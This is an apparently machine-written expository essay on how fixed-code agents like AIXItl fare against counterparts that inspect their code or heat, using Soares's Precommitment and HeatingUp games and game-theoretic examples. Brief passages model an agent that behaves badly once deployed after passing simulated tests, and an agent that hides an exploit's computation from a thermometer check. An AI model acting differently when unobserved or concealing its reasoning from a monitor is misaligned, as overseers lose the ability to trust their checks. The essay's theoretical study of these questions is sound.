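# How agents that cannot modify themselves are exploited by counterparts that verify their dispositions

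## Agents, dispositions and what it means to verify one

How well an agent does when dealing with others often depends on what they know about how it will act. A program that cannot change its own code can do badly because of how it is built, even if it chooses each action well, when the other side can read the program, predict its choices or measure the machine that runs it. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (Nate Soares, 2014) illustrates this with two small games, the Precommitment game and HeatingUp, in which even an extremely capable learning program falls short.

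People face a similar difficulty. Suppose a roofer abandons a job whenever a better-paid one turns up. A homeowner who always checks references calls three of his former customers, hears the same story from each, and puts off the work for another year, though the price would have suited them both. The roofer may intend to finish this time, but he can't show it, and she has no reason to take his word. He loses the job because of a rule he is known to follow, not because of anything he has done to her roof.

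*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an agent broadly enough to cover both the roofer and the program. An agent is a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent acts, the environment returns a perception, and a policy determines the next action from the history so far. The policy is the agent's disposition, the rule that fixes what it would do in each situation, including situations that never arise. The counterpart is the other party, whose behaviour depends on what it learns about the agent. Verification is any check by which the counterpart learns about the agent's disposition.

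Watching an agent act is a weak way to verify its disposition. Suppose the agent sees the counterpart's move and then either cooperates or defects. It can have any of four dispositions: always cooperate, always defect, copy the counterpart, or do the opposite. A counterpart that cooperates and gets cooperation back still cannot tell whether the agent is copying it or always cooperates, which it would want to know before defecting. With ten distinguishable situations and two actions in each, there are 1,024 dispositions, and one observation rules out only half of them. Reading the agent's code could in principle reveal at once which disposition it has.

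### What "cannot modify itself" can mean

A fixed-code agent cannot change, or cannot consider changing, the program that produces its actions. The term covers three rather different situations.

In the simplest case, the hardware prevents the agent from changing itself. Soares imagines running AIXItl, an idealised learning program described below, inside a simulated robot whose computer keeps its program, input and output in separate registers. AIXItl chooses what goes into the output register but has no control over the register that holds its program. Soares argues that if the output were wired to the program register instead, the result would no longer be AIXItl, and almost nothing would be known about how it behaves, not even whether its successor would still have a model of its environment. A commenter on the post suggested treating each output as a temporary program, running it to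 completion, and then restoring AIXItl from a backup. The visible code would change, but AIXItl would still make the decisions. Whether the hardware allows an agent to modify itself therefore depends partly on what counts as part of the agent.

An agent's reasoning may also leave out such an option, even if its hardware would permit it. Soares points out that AIXI, the unbounded version of AIXItl, plans as though it will go on being AIXI. It would use no resources to shield its own circuits from a stray cosmic ray, because it considers no world in which those circuits do its thinking. The extent of this limitation is disputed. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that AIXI's hypotheses concern only its own inputs and their possible causes, so it cannot directly represent a world without itself. A commenter writing as Cyan replied that those hypotheses are programs that model whole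 universes, and that such a program can describe a world without the agent. Another commenter imagined an AIXI spread over several machines, which could discover by experiment that losing one machine ends its data and control at that site. These objections give some reason to think AIXI can learn about the machines it runs on, but less reason to think it could ever choose to become a different kind of agent, because the formula that selects its actions stays the same whatever it learns.

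Finally, a designer may freeze the code before deployment. The machine and the agent's reasoning may both allow a rewrite, but the designer has given the agent no way to make one. The code stays fixed only until the next release, when someone outside the agent can choose a new disposition with the counterpart in mind. The problem is therefore much milder than in the other two cases, at least for the designer.

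An agent with fixed code can still act differently at different times. A thermostat never rewrites itself, but it switches the heating on and off. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point about AIXI, whose actions adapt to what it perceives even though nothing in the environment overwrites its policy. A fixed program can learn over many rounds that a counterpart punishes defection, and cooperate from then on.

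In principle, an agent with fixed code can do as well as one that rewrites itself if the counterpart responds only to the agent's outputs. A deterministic program that rewrites itself still produces a definite action after each history, and a fixed program that simulates all the rewriting would produce the same actions, though it might need more time or memory. Fixed code becomes a handicap when the counterpart responds to something other than the outputs, such as the text of the program or the heat of the processor. Soares makes this point by describing the program itself as an output that AIXItl does not control.

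### Agents behind a wall and agents in the world

Most formal theories of rational action omit such extra outputs. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two machines that share one tape for actions and one for perceptions. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot read. The model lets the environment predict the agent from its past actions, but not inspect its program or time its calculations. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the two as completely separated except for two slits, one for what the agent senses and one for what it does.

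Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare an agent of this kind to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, but he never has to think about his own brain because it is not in the game. Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent. She is a physical part of the world she is trying to change, so others can observe and alter her computation. Demski and Garrabrant write that she has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about herself and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. The first and last of these features matter most for verification, because a counterpart can examine Emmy's parts as it would any other object and may learn about her through channels she did not choose to use.

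Formal treatments of embedding differ in how much of the old model they keep. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) defines an intelligence whose environment computes it, can modify it, and limits it in time and space. In the most extreme version, the agent is a set of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. But it does describe any program on a real computer.

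### AIXI and AIXItl

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an optimal learning agent, is the standard example of an agent that is separate from its environment. It starts with every environment that a computer program could produce and gives each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so simpler environments count for more. As perceptions arrive, it discards the programs that contradict them. It then calculates the expected total reward of each course of action under the remaining programs and takes the first step of the best one.

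Suppose, for example, that only two programs remain, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which rescale to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The shorter program gives a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for B, and the longer gives 0 for A and 3 for B. The expected reward is then 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so AIXI takes A. If the longer program gave 5 for B instead, the expected reward of B would be 1.0 and AIXI would take B.

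No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. AIXItl is a version that limits each program's running time to t and its length to l. It first searches all proofs up to a set length and keeps the programs of at most l bits that are proved never to overstate their expected reward. In each cycle it runs every remaining program for at most t steps. Each program returns an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. The work per cycle grows in proportion to t·2<sup>l</sup>, and 2<sup>l</sup> is already about a billion when l is 30. AIXItl runs the same procedure in every cycle, even when the decision is easy.

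Hutter proved that AIXItl ranks at least as high as any program with the same limits on length and computation time, on a measure that compares programs' provable estimates of their expected reward. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that act well but cannot prove it. Leike and Hutter (2015) found in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that even AIXI can misbehave drastically after an unlucky choice of the reference machine used to measure program length. They also found that every policy passes one of the usual tests of optimality in the class of all computable environments.

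The bounded agent, AIXItl, also assigns zero probability to its own existence, as Soares argued in 2015. It considers only environments that run for at most t steps per cycle, but it needs more than t steps itself, so any world that contained it would be too slow to be among its hypotheses. AIXItl is a useful test case here because it is about as capable as a fixed-code agent can be, so when it does badly against a counterpart that inspects it, a lack of intelligence can't explain the result.

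### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The table lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

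A best response is the action that gives a player the most for a given choice by the other player. If the counterpart cooperates, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the counterpart defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is the best response either way, and the same holds for the counterpart. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other. The only one here is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would prefer the 2 they would each get if both cooperated.

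A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. A player finds it by choosing the action whose worst outcome is best. Cooperation can bring 0 and defection never brings less than 1, so the security level is 1. Choosing at random doesn't raise it, because an agent that cooperates with probability p gets only 1 − p on average against a counterpart that defects.

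The argument for mutual defection treats the other player's choice as fixed and independent of one's own. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, trace this to the assumption that an agent is separate from its world. When two identical copies of a program play each other, they will choose alike, so each gets 2 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will therefore cooperate, although classical game theory still recommends defection.

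### Forgone gain and extracted loss

A counterpart's ability to check the agent can hurt the agent in two ways, and discussions of the subject easily run them together.

A forgone gain is the benefit an agent misses because it cannot show the disposition its counterpart requires. Suppose a counterpart in the Prisoner's Dilemma reads the agent's program, cooperates if it finds that the agent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Game theorists study such arrangements under the name program equilibrium. An agent whose code always defects gets a payoff of 1. If its code had shown that it would cooperate, it would have got 2, so the forgone gain is 1. The check did not make the agent worse off, because a counterpart that could not read the program would have defected anyway.

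An extracted loss is how much worse off an agent is because its counterpart verified its disposition. Suppose the two are dividing 10 units. The counterpart proposes a split in whole units, and if the agent refuses, both get nothing. The agent's program accepts any offer of 1 or more. A counterpart that has not seen the program thinks there is an even chance that the agent will refuse anything below 4. Offering 4 would leave it with 6 for certain, while offering 1 would leave it with 9 half the time, or 4.5 on average, so it offers 4. A counterpart that has read the program offers 1, and the agent accepts. The agent gets 1 instead of 4, so the extracted loss is 3.

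Accepting the offer is the agent's best response, since 1 is better than nothing, and its payoff stays above its security level, which is 0 in this game. But the counterpart can exploit the agent because it yields predictably. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay on agents that hurry to bind themselves before others do, describes how agents that care only about consequences share this weakness and yield to credible threats unless they expect yielding to invite more threats.

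The kind of harm an agent suffers depends on what the counterpart would have done without knowing the agent's disposition. The homeowner would not have hired anyone without references, so the roofer's bad references left him no worse off than having none, and his only harm was a forgone gain. If she had been ready to hire him until a neighbour mentioned his habits, losing the job would have been an extracted loss.

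## The Precommitment and HeatingUp games

Both of Soares's 2014 games involve a robot called Rob and a counterpart called Omega, which learns something about the machine that chooses Rob's actions. If that machine runs AIXItl, Rob gets less than he could with a far simpler program.

### Botworld

The Precommitment game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid world that Soares and Benja Fallenstein designed in 2014 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute introduced it as a toy environment for studying self-modifying agents, and the robots' computations are part of the world. According to *Exploring Botworld*, the designers wanted simple, concrete versions of situations that existing theories of AI handle clumsily, such as one in which others can read an agent's code.

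*Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014) gives the rules as a program. Each cell of the grid can hold robots and items. A robot has a frame, an inventory, a processor and numbered memory registers. Register 0 holds its program, register 1 its input and register 2 its output. On every timestep, the simulator takes one command from each robot's output register and empties the register. It then works out the commands' effects, writes the results into the input registers, and runs each processor for up to a set number of instructions.

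A robot can move, lift or drop an item, inspect another robot, destroy or build a robot, or pass. Robots in the same cell normally see only each other's frames and inventories. A successful inspection also returns the other robot's processor and its whole memory, including its program.

None of these commands rewrites a robot's own registers, but the instructions inside the processor can write to any register, including register 0. A program that runs repeatedly has to write to register 0, because the processor deletes each instruction from there as it carries it out. In the small programming language that comes with *Exploring Botworld*, the instruction for running a subroutine copies the subroutine into register 0. Replacing its own program is therefore routine for a Botworld machine. AIXItl can't do this in the Precommitment game because Soares connects it to the machine so that its choices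 go only into register 2.

### The trade and the check

The Precommitment game uses two cells and lasts five timesteps. Rob starts in the left cell, its home, with cargo worth $1. Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and enough shields that Rob cannot destroy it in time. Rob's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end, so it scores $1 by staying home.

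Omega will drop its cargo on step 3 if Rob is going to drop its own on the same step. To make the trade, Rob moves right on step 1, waits on step 2 while Omega inspects it, drops the $1 on step 3, lifts the $100 on step 4 and carries it home on step 5. This schedule leaves no spare steps, and Omega has to commit before it sees Rob drop anything.

It reads the first eight registers and compares them with a template instead of simulating Rob's machine, which may be running an enormous program. Registers 0 to 2 have their usual roles, and the other five must hold the following:

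| Register | Required contents |
|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing |
| 4 | The command to drop the first item in the inventory |
| 5 | A wait loop that runs register 6 when it ends |
| 6 | A short program that copies register 4 into the output register and then runs register 7 |
| 7 | A wait loop that can run any other register when it ends |

A wait loop repeats until the output register is empty. The simulator empties that register once per timestep, so a machine that has just issued a command can use the loop to do nothing until the next step. A machine that fits the template exits the loop in register 5, issues the command to drop the cargo, and enters the loop in register 7. It stays there until the simulator collects the command, so it cannot change the command first. The template binds Rob for only one action. After that, register 7 can pass control to any program, such as one that picks up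 the $100 and goes home.

A program that was certain to drop the cargo but whose registers were arranged differently would fail the check. Omega accepts such false negatives to avoid false positives, in which it would drop $100 for a robot that kept its own cargo. The check also takes very little computation, and Omega's own program needs only four states.

### Why AIXItl never gets the $100

Soares wrote a small program that wins the game, but it follows a fixed script and learns nothing. He wanted to know whether a program that starts without knowing the rules could learn to win. To give AIXItl time to learn, he repeated the game and let Rob's memory carry over between rounds. AIXItl's reward in each round is the value of the cargo in the left cell if Rob is there at the end, and zero otherwise.

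Over many rounds, AIXItl could learn that Omega never drops its cargo for a robot that just walks over and waits, and it could inspect Omega and read the template. But AIXItl chooses only Rob's commands, and the reward also depends on what is in Rob's registers. Let a be the five commands and m the contents of the first eight registers when Omega looks. The reward R(a, m) is 100 only if a is the right sequence and m fits the template. An agent that controls both a and m can search for the largest value of R(a, m). AIXItl's implementation fixes m at some value m₀, so AIXItl can get no more than the largest value of R(a, m₀), which is 1.

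AIXItl can't fit the template by luck either, because a machine that fits it is about to run the short program in register 6 and so is not running AIXItl at that moment. The unbounded AIXI would do no better, since it too chooses only its outputs. Soares reached this conclusion by argument because AIXItl is far too slow to test in practice.

The harm to Rob is a forgone gain of $99. If Omega could not inspect anyone, it would have no reason to drop its cargo, and Rob would still end up with $1. Soares gives no payoffs for Omega, so we can't tell what Omega loses when the trade fails.

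Botworld's rules seem to allow a partial workaround. The build command assembles a new robot from parts in the cell and loads its memory with whatever the builder specifies. AIXItl could issue that command through its output register, and so write Omega's template into another robot even though it can't write it into itself. The Precommitment game as Soares describes it includes no spare parts, and building a robot would take at least one more step than the five available. In a longer game with spare parts, AIXItl could learn to build a robot to act for it, and its own fixed code would matter much less.

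### HeatingUp

Few counterparts would insist on an exact arrangement of registers. Soares devised HeatingUp to show that AIXItl can have a similar problem with a counterpart that reads no code. Botworld has no temperature, so HeatingUp is only a thought experiment.

Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. Exploiting requires Rob to first run a long computation, which heats up its machine, and Omega can measure the heat. The table lists Rob's payoff first.

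| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rob cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Rob exploits** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Unlike a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Omega gets more by cooperating with a cooperative Rob (2) than by defecting (1). It defects only to avoid getting 0 if Rob exploits it. Suppose Omega had no thermometer and thought that Rob would cooperate with probability q. It would expect 2q from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it would cooperate if q were above one half. But Rob never does worse by exploiting, and gets 3 instead of 2 if Omega cooperates. If Omega understands this, it will expect Rob to exploit and will defect, and each will get 1.

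Omega and Rob can still cooperate if Omega can measure Rob's temperature. Soares imagines a paranoid Omega that defects if and only if Rob heats up. A Rob that stays cool can't have worked out how to exploit Omega, so Omega can safely cooperate with it, and each gets 2. If Rob heats up, each gets 1 whatever Rob does.

AIXItl always heats up because it runs its full search in every cycle, even when it ends up cooperating. Since Omega always sees a hot machine, AIXItl gets 1 whether it cooperates or exploits. A trivial program that always cooperates would get 2.

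Repeating the game against this Omega doesn't help, because AIXItl never plays a round while cool and so can't learn from its own games that Omega cooperates with cool robots. It might learn this by watching Omega play against others, but even then none of its outputs could bring about the better reward.

Omega defects only to protect itself, and it gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get from a Rob it could trust. If Omega would have defected even without a thermometer, the harm to AIXItl is a forgone gain of 1. If Omega would have cooperated without one, AIXItl could have exploited it and got 3, so the measurement lowers AIXItl's payoff by 2. That is an extracted loss by the earlier definition, though Omega has only raised its own payoff from 0 to 1.

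### The box with a thermometer

Soares returned to the idea in 2015 with a version that has no second player. An agent faces a box of ten prizes that is meant to give each agent only one. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute and very hard to run backwards. The box contains a thermometer, and if the agent gets too hot, the box destroys itself and all the prizes. The agent therefore gets 0 if it overheats, and otherwise gets 1 for P or 10 for X.

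The box gives a hot agent less than Omega does. In HeatingUp, a hot Rob still gets 1, as it would from a distrustful Omega with no thermometer. With the box, a hot agent loses even the one prize it was entitled to. If AIXItl overheated, it would get 0, whereas from a box without a thermometer it could get at least 1, and 10 if it reversed the hash. The measurement therefore leaves an overheated AIXItl worse off, though nobody gains what it loses.

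Soares says that whether a clever agent could compute X without ever getting too hot depends on its environment and hardware. How hot a machine gets depends largely on how fast it works, so an agent might spread the computation out. Suppose that reversing the hash takes a million joules and that the box tolerates 30 watts. An agent that keeps to 30 watts will finish in a little over nine hours and take all ten prizes. Omega's test in HeatingUp has the same weakness. If Rob has enough time, or can work out the exploit before Omega starts measuring, Rob can carry out the exploit while its machine stays cool.

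The box also exposes a gap in Hutter's framework, which scores an agent by how well its actions do in environments that respond to those actions. In front of the box, the reward also depends on how much heat the agent gave off while choosing, and Soares argues that no environment in the framework can represent this. Hutter's optimality results still hold for agents separated from their environments, but the games show that the results need not hold for a physical machine. A theory that covered such machines would have to define what an embedded agent could have done instead. Soares considers this problem unsolved because, if the agent and its world are both deterministic, it is unclear what it means to suppose that the agent had acted differently.

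### Rewriting the program or controlling the computation

Soares presents HeatingUp as a case where an agent needs to modify its source code, but it would be enough for the agent to control how much it computes, which AIXItl cannot do. For example, a program could start with a quick check for a thermometer, cooperate at once if it finds one, and otherwise search fully for the best action. This program gets 2 without ever changing its code.

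A designer who knows about thermometers can write the quick check in advance, or an agent could learn it from experience by storing a rule after one round and consulting it before searching in the next. AIXItl can't use such a rule to skip the search, because its definition requires the full search in every cycle, and a version that skipped it would lose AIXItl's guarantee. The designer could instead lower AIXItl's limits. Cutting the maximum program length l from 30 bits to 20 reduces the work by a factor of about a thousand, which might keep the machine cool enough, but it would also make AIXItl less capable in every other situation.

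In Botworld, rewriting a program differs little from running it, because a program runs a subroutine by copying it into register 0. This is true even in the Precommitment game, which seems to demand more because Omega looks at the registers themselves. Soares's winning script already contains Omega's template and switches to it at the right moment, so it does only what its author provided for. An agent has to compose new code only when it meets a template that its designer did not foresee.

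### Objections and replies

One complaint is that the Precommitment game is unfair, because anyone can make an agent look foolish by inventing a game that punishes that agent in particular. Soares accepts that such games can be invented, but argues that his does not single out AIXItl. Omega accepts any machine that fits the template, and an agent with access to its own registers could read Omega's code and comply. The complaint still has some force, because Omega also turns away robots that would have kept the bargain. Banks do much the same when they refuse a loan to a reliable person who lacks the right papers. They can't investigate everyone, so they ask for something easy to check that few unreliable people could produce. HeatingUp is easier to defend as fair, because in that game a long computation makes exploitation possible.

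Soares's claim that a sufficiently rational agent should be able to win rests on intuition. As one commenter pointed out, his winning script succeeds because its author knew the rules. An agent that had to discover them by rewriting itself might well destroy itself first. In Soares's code, if a program runs into a single invalid instruction, the simulator wipes every register in the robot's memory. Soares thought it might be possible to train a variant of AIXItl that could rewrite its registers and win, but he did not know how to do it, or whether anyone could.

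Another commenter proposed doing this with the backup scheme mentioned earlier, which restores AIXItl after each program it outputs. This "virtual" AIXItl perceives the state of the robot's machine. For safety, it writes its programs in a language in which every program halts and none can directly access the backup.

This scheme looks able to win the Precommitment game. Omega checks only eight registers, so the backup can be stored in another, and register 7 can hand control to the code that reloads it. A bad guess would lose one round, if the language also rules out the invalid instructions that wipe the memory. The scheme might even win HeatingUp. AIXItl could think before the game, then output a program that cooperates throughout while AIXItl stays idle in the backup. But such a program could just as well contain the exploit, so a careful Omega would start measuring sooner.

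Soares argues that a rewired AIXItl is no longer AIXItl. He is right if the output permanently overwrites the program, but his argument is less convincing against the backup scheme, where AIXItl returns unchanged in every cycle and only the range of possible actions is different. A third commenter made a similar point by separating AIXItl from the "router" that turns its outputs into the robot's movements. If the router could not move the robot to the right, no program would win the game, however intelligent.

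Together these objections refute the claim that no AIXItl could ever win the Precommitment game. They do less to solve the general problem, because any router will leave some physical effects of the machine outside AIXItl's control, and a counterpart may respond to those. The proposer of the backup scheme also admitted that his AIXItl would have no control over its backup and would not understand that it could die.

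With a thermometer and a mirror, AIXItl could come to favour hypotheses in HeatingUp that describe a hot machine in the room and an Omega that defects because the machine is hot. But when AIXItl plans, it evaluates an action by feeding it into each hypothesis and calculating the perceptions that follow. Even a hypothesis that simulates the machine in full, including its waste heat, takes the machine's next action from outside the simulation. Changes inside the simulated machine can therefore affect what AIXItl expects to perceive, but not how it expects to choose. One critic who had defended AIXI at length conceded this point, but became unsure after reading AIXI's definition more closely.

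Sensing heat helps only if one of the agent's outputs can change the heat. If Rob had a powerful enough fan, it could learn to switch the fan on, as it would learn any other useful action, and Rob would then be cool when Omega checked. The fan would also hide the heat Rob produced while working out an exploit.

One reader suggested the opposite tactic, in which Rob runs hot all the time but cooperates in most rounds. Omega could then no longer use Rob's temperature to predict its move. If Rob cooperated in 60 per cent of rounds and Omega always cooperated, Rob would average 2.4, which is more than it gets by staying cool, and Omega would average 1.2, which is more than it gets by defecting. AIXItl runs hot anyway, and could learn to play like this against an Omega that adapts. Soares replied that his Omega transparently follows its rule of defecting against heat, and that other strategies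 may well work against an Omega without that commitment. AIXItl's failure in HeatingUp therefore depends on Omega's commitment as well as on AIXItl's own code.

The commenter who described the router pointed out that humans cannot rewrite themselves at will either. Nobody can will her brain to become a fixed list of commands or to stop giving off heat. Soares answered that human limits are no reason to stop caring about what an ideal agent could do. Another reader noted that people can reduce their ability to think by external means that others can verify, such as sitting in an ice bath or taking a sedative. The first commenter's objection does show that the games give no reason to rank AIXItl below humans. But Soares was arguing that AIXItl is not the ideal that designers of intelligent machines should try to approximate, and that argument only requires that some possible agent does better.

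### Formal work on embedded versions of AIXI

The case against AIXI as an embedded agent long rested on informal arguments like these. When Wyeth introduced his paper with Hutter in May 2025, he wrote that he could not find a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent. The paper reviews several earlier variants of AIXI that researchers including Hutter designed to be part of their worlds.

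One of them, reflective AIXI, addresses AIXI's inability to consider environments that contain an agent exactly like itself. AIXI has this limitation because it is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. With the oracle available to both, the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it reasons about. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because a computer can approximate reflective AIXI with a procedure that keeps improving as it runs. Its main limitation, in their view, is that it still assumes unlimited computation. That assumption rules out the difficulty in HeatingUp, where an agent is penalized for computing too much.

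Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. AIXI assumes that all its later actions will be optimal, whereas Self-AIXI predicts how it will behave and chooses the action that looks best given that prediction, so it plans only one step ahead. According to Wyeth and Hutter, however, it starts by assuming that agent and environment are independent. This assumption fits Soares's games badly, because Omega responds to the program that Rob is running.

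In the 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct modification, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI has hypotheses about how its perceptions depend on its actions, but none about where the actions come from. Joint AIXI uses a single probability distribution for the whole history of actions and perceptions, as though the same rules had generated both.

Wyeth and Hutter's negative result concerns a very simple environment, which returns whatever bit the agent has just output. They show that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never settles on the right prediction. The probability it assigns to the whole series of perceptions up to time t falls to zero as t grows. No computer program can generate such a sequence of actions, but AIXI is itself uncomputable, so this alone does not rule out AIXI producing one.

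The positive result depends on a small correction to the model. The model assigns some probability to the history stopping, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. The correction divides each of these probabilities by their sum, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. With this change, the probability the model assigns to the correct next perception tends to 1 in any deterministic environment that keeps producing perceptions, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance.

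Neither result settles Soares's games, because both concern prediction. Both also allow an adversary to pick the agent's actions, while a real agent might never choose the sequences that cause trouble. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Even good prediction would not be enough in HeatingUp, because an agent that ran hot in every round could predict Omega's defection perfectly and still get 1.

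## How a known disposition gives the other side leverage

In both of Soares's games, the program that chooses Rob's actions also gives Omega something to react to. A few symbols help to separate the two effects, though Soares does not use them himself. An agent's disposition d produces an action a(d) and a signal s(d), such as the text of its code or the heat of its processor. The counterpart sees the signal and makes a reply, r(s(d)). The agent's payoff is then

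u(a(d), r(s(d))).

The disposition d affects this payoff through both what the agent does and what the counterpart learns. Someone who could choose the agent's program would look for the d that maximizes the whole expression. A fixed-code agent gives off the same signal s₀ whatever it decides, so it can only look for the action a that maximizes u(a, r(s₀)). In HeatingUp, s₀ is a hot machine, so AIXItl gets 1 whichever action it takes.

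A counterpart that knows an agent's disposition can choose its best response to the agent's strategy, withhold a benefit, or threaten the agent when it knows the agent will yield.

### Best responses to a known strategy

In matching pennies, the agent and its counterpart each show heads or tails at the same moment. The counterpart wins 1 from the agent if the coins match and pays the agent 1 if they differ. Suppose the agent's program alternates between heads and tails. A counterpart that knows nothing about the program and guesses at random will be right half the time, so the agent will break even on average. A counterpart that has read the program will match it in every round, and the agent will lose 1 each time. A more complicated sequence wouldn't help, because the counterpart could run the same program one step ahead.

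The agent can break even against a counterpart that has read its code if its code makes it toss a fair coin that the counterpart cannot see, because knowing the rule then gives the counterpart no advantage. If the coin is biased and lands heads with probability p, the counterpart will always show the likelier side, and the agent's average payoff will be −|2p − 1|. An agent that shows heads 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.2 per round.

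The timing of the agent's random choice also matters. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with robots that play rock-paper-scissors. Uniform-bot picks each move with probability one third, using a random number generator inside the robot. An opponent that knows only these probabilities gains no advantage, but one that can predict the generator wins every time. If the robot's owner instead chooses a Rock-bot, a Paper-bot or a Scissors-bot at random and sends it to play, each move is still equally likely, but anyone who inspects the robot knows its move.

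In matching pennies, the agent with the fixed sequence has an extracted loss of 1 per round. Its payoff also falls below its security level, which is 0 because an agent can guarantee that average by choosing each move with a fair coin flip its opponent can't see.

### Withheld benefits and threats

In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss. A counterpart can also hurt an agent when both would gain from a deal, by refusing to deal with it, as Omega does in the Precommitment game.

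*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) includes a model in which a tester runs an agent in simulation, perhaps several times in a row, and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. A single bad action in simulation ends the game, by default with a payoff of 0 for the agent. The agent can't distinguish simulation from reality, so it has to follow the same rule in both.

Suppose that, once deployed, the agent gets 1 for behaving well and 5 for behaving badly. If it behaves well with probability g, it passes n tests with probability g<sup>n</sup>, and its expected payoff is g<sup>n</sup>(5 − 4g). With one test, the best value of g is 0.625, which gives the agent about 1.56. With four or more tests, the agent does best by always behaving well, which gives it 1.

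An agent whose code fixes g at one half will pass all ten tests about once in a thousand attempts, so its expected payoff is close to 0. If the tester would never have deployed an untested agent, the agent's forgone gain is nearly 1. If the tester would have deployed the agent without a test, the agent's payoff would have averaged 3, and nearly all of that is an extracted loss.

A counterpart can exploit the way an agent answers demands by finding out whether the agent would give in to a threat, and making the threat only if it would. Here a(d) has to stand for a whole rule for answering demands, because the agent's action depends on what the counterpart has just done. The agent in the earlier bargaining example lost out in much the same way, although its counterpart didn't need to make a threat.

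A counterpart that only wants to profit has no reason to threaten an agent known never to give in. But Omega in the Precommitment game has no use for a stubborn Rob and would keep its $100.

### When being seen is an advantage

An agent can also gain when a counterpart knows its strategy. Conitzer and Sandholm showed how in 2006 with the following game, in which the agent is the row player and its payoff is listed first.

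| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, the row player does better with Up whatever the column player does. The column player can work this out and goes Left, so the row player gets 2. But if the row player visibly commits to Down, the column player does better by going Right, and the row player gets 3. The row player gains by showing that it will take an action that is worse for it in both columns.

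Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala explain in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* that a mixture does better still. Suppose the row player visibly commits to playing Up with probability p. The column player expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it goes Right if p is below one half. The row player then gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which approaches 3.5 as p approaches one half. At exactly one half the column player is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it chooses the reply that is better for the row player.

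The column player must see the odds but not the result of the draw. If it could see the result, it would go Left whenever the row player was about to play Up, and the row player would get 2 half the time and 3 the other half. That average of 2.5 is worse than the 3 the row player would get by committing to Down.

An agent built to choose the best action for each possible reply will play Up. It gets 2 whether or not the column player has read its code, so being visible does not harm it, but a different visible program would earn 1.5 more. One remedy that leaves the program unchanged is to commit to payments that depend on the outcome, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) study in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*. If the row player always plays Up but credibly promises the column player slightly more than 1 for going Right, the column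 player will accept, and the row player will keep nearly 3.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers can gain by visibly giving up their freedom to act. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg had shown in 1934 that a firm with one competitor can gain by committing to how much it will produce. Suppose that production costs nothing and that the price is 12 minus the two firms' total output. If the firms choose their output at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm visibly commits to producing 6, the other's best response is to produce 3. The price falls to 3, so the committed firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9. The rival would have been better off if it had been unable to see the commitment.

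*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) models a game in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it and always chooses a best reply. The paper shows that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as the same player's payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. Much of the reason is that the leader can always commit to its strategy from a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's strategy from that equilibrium will still be a best reply. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal coordinates the players' choices.

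The result holds only if the leader can commit to a mixture of actions, since in matching pennies a leader who visibly commits to one action loses every round. The follower must see the strategy correctly and take it as given, so it can't respond with threats of its own, and there must be only two players. Von Stengel and Zamir warn that most of their conclusions fail with three or more, which matters for a program that many parties can read at once.

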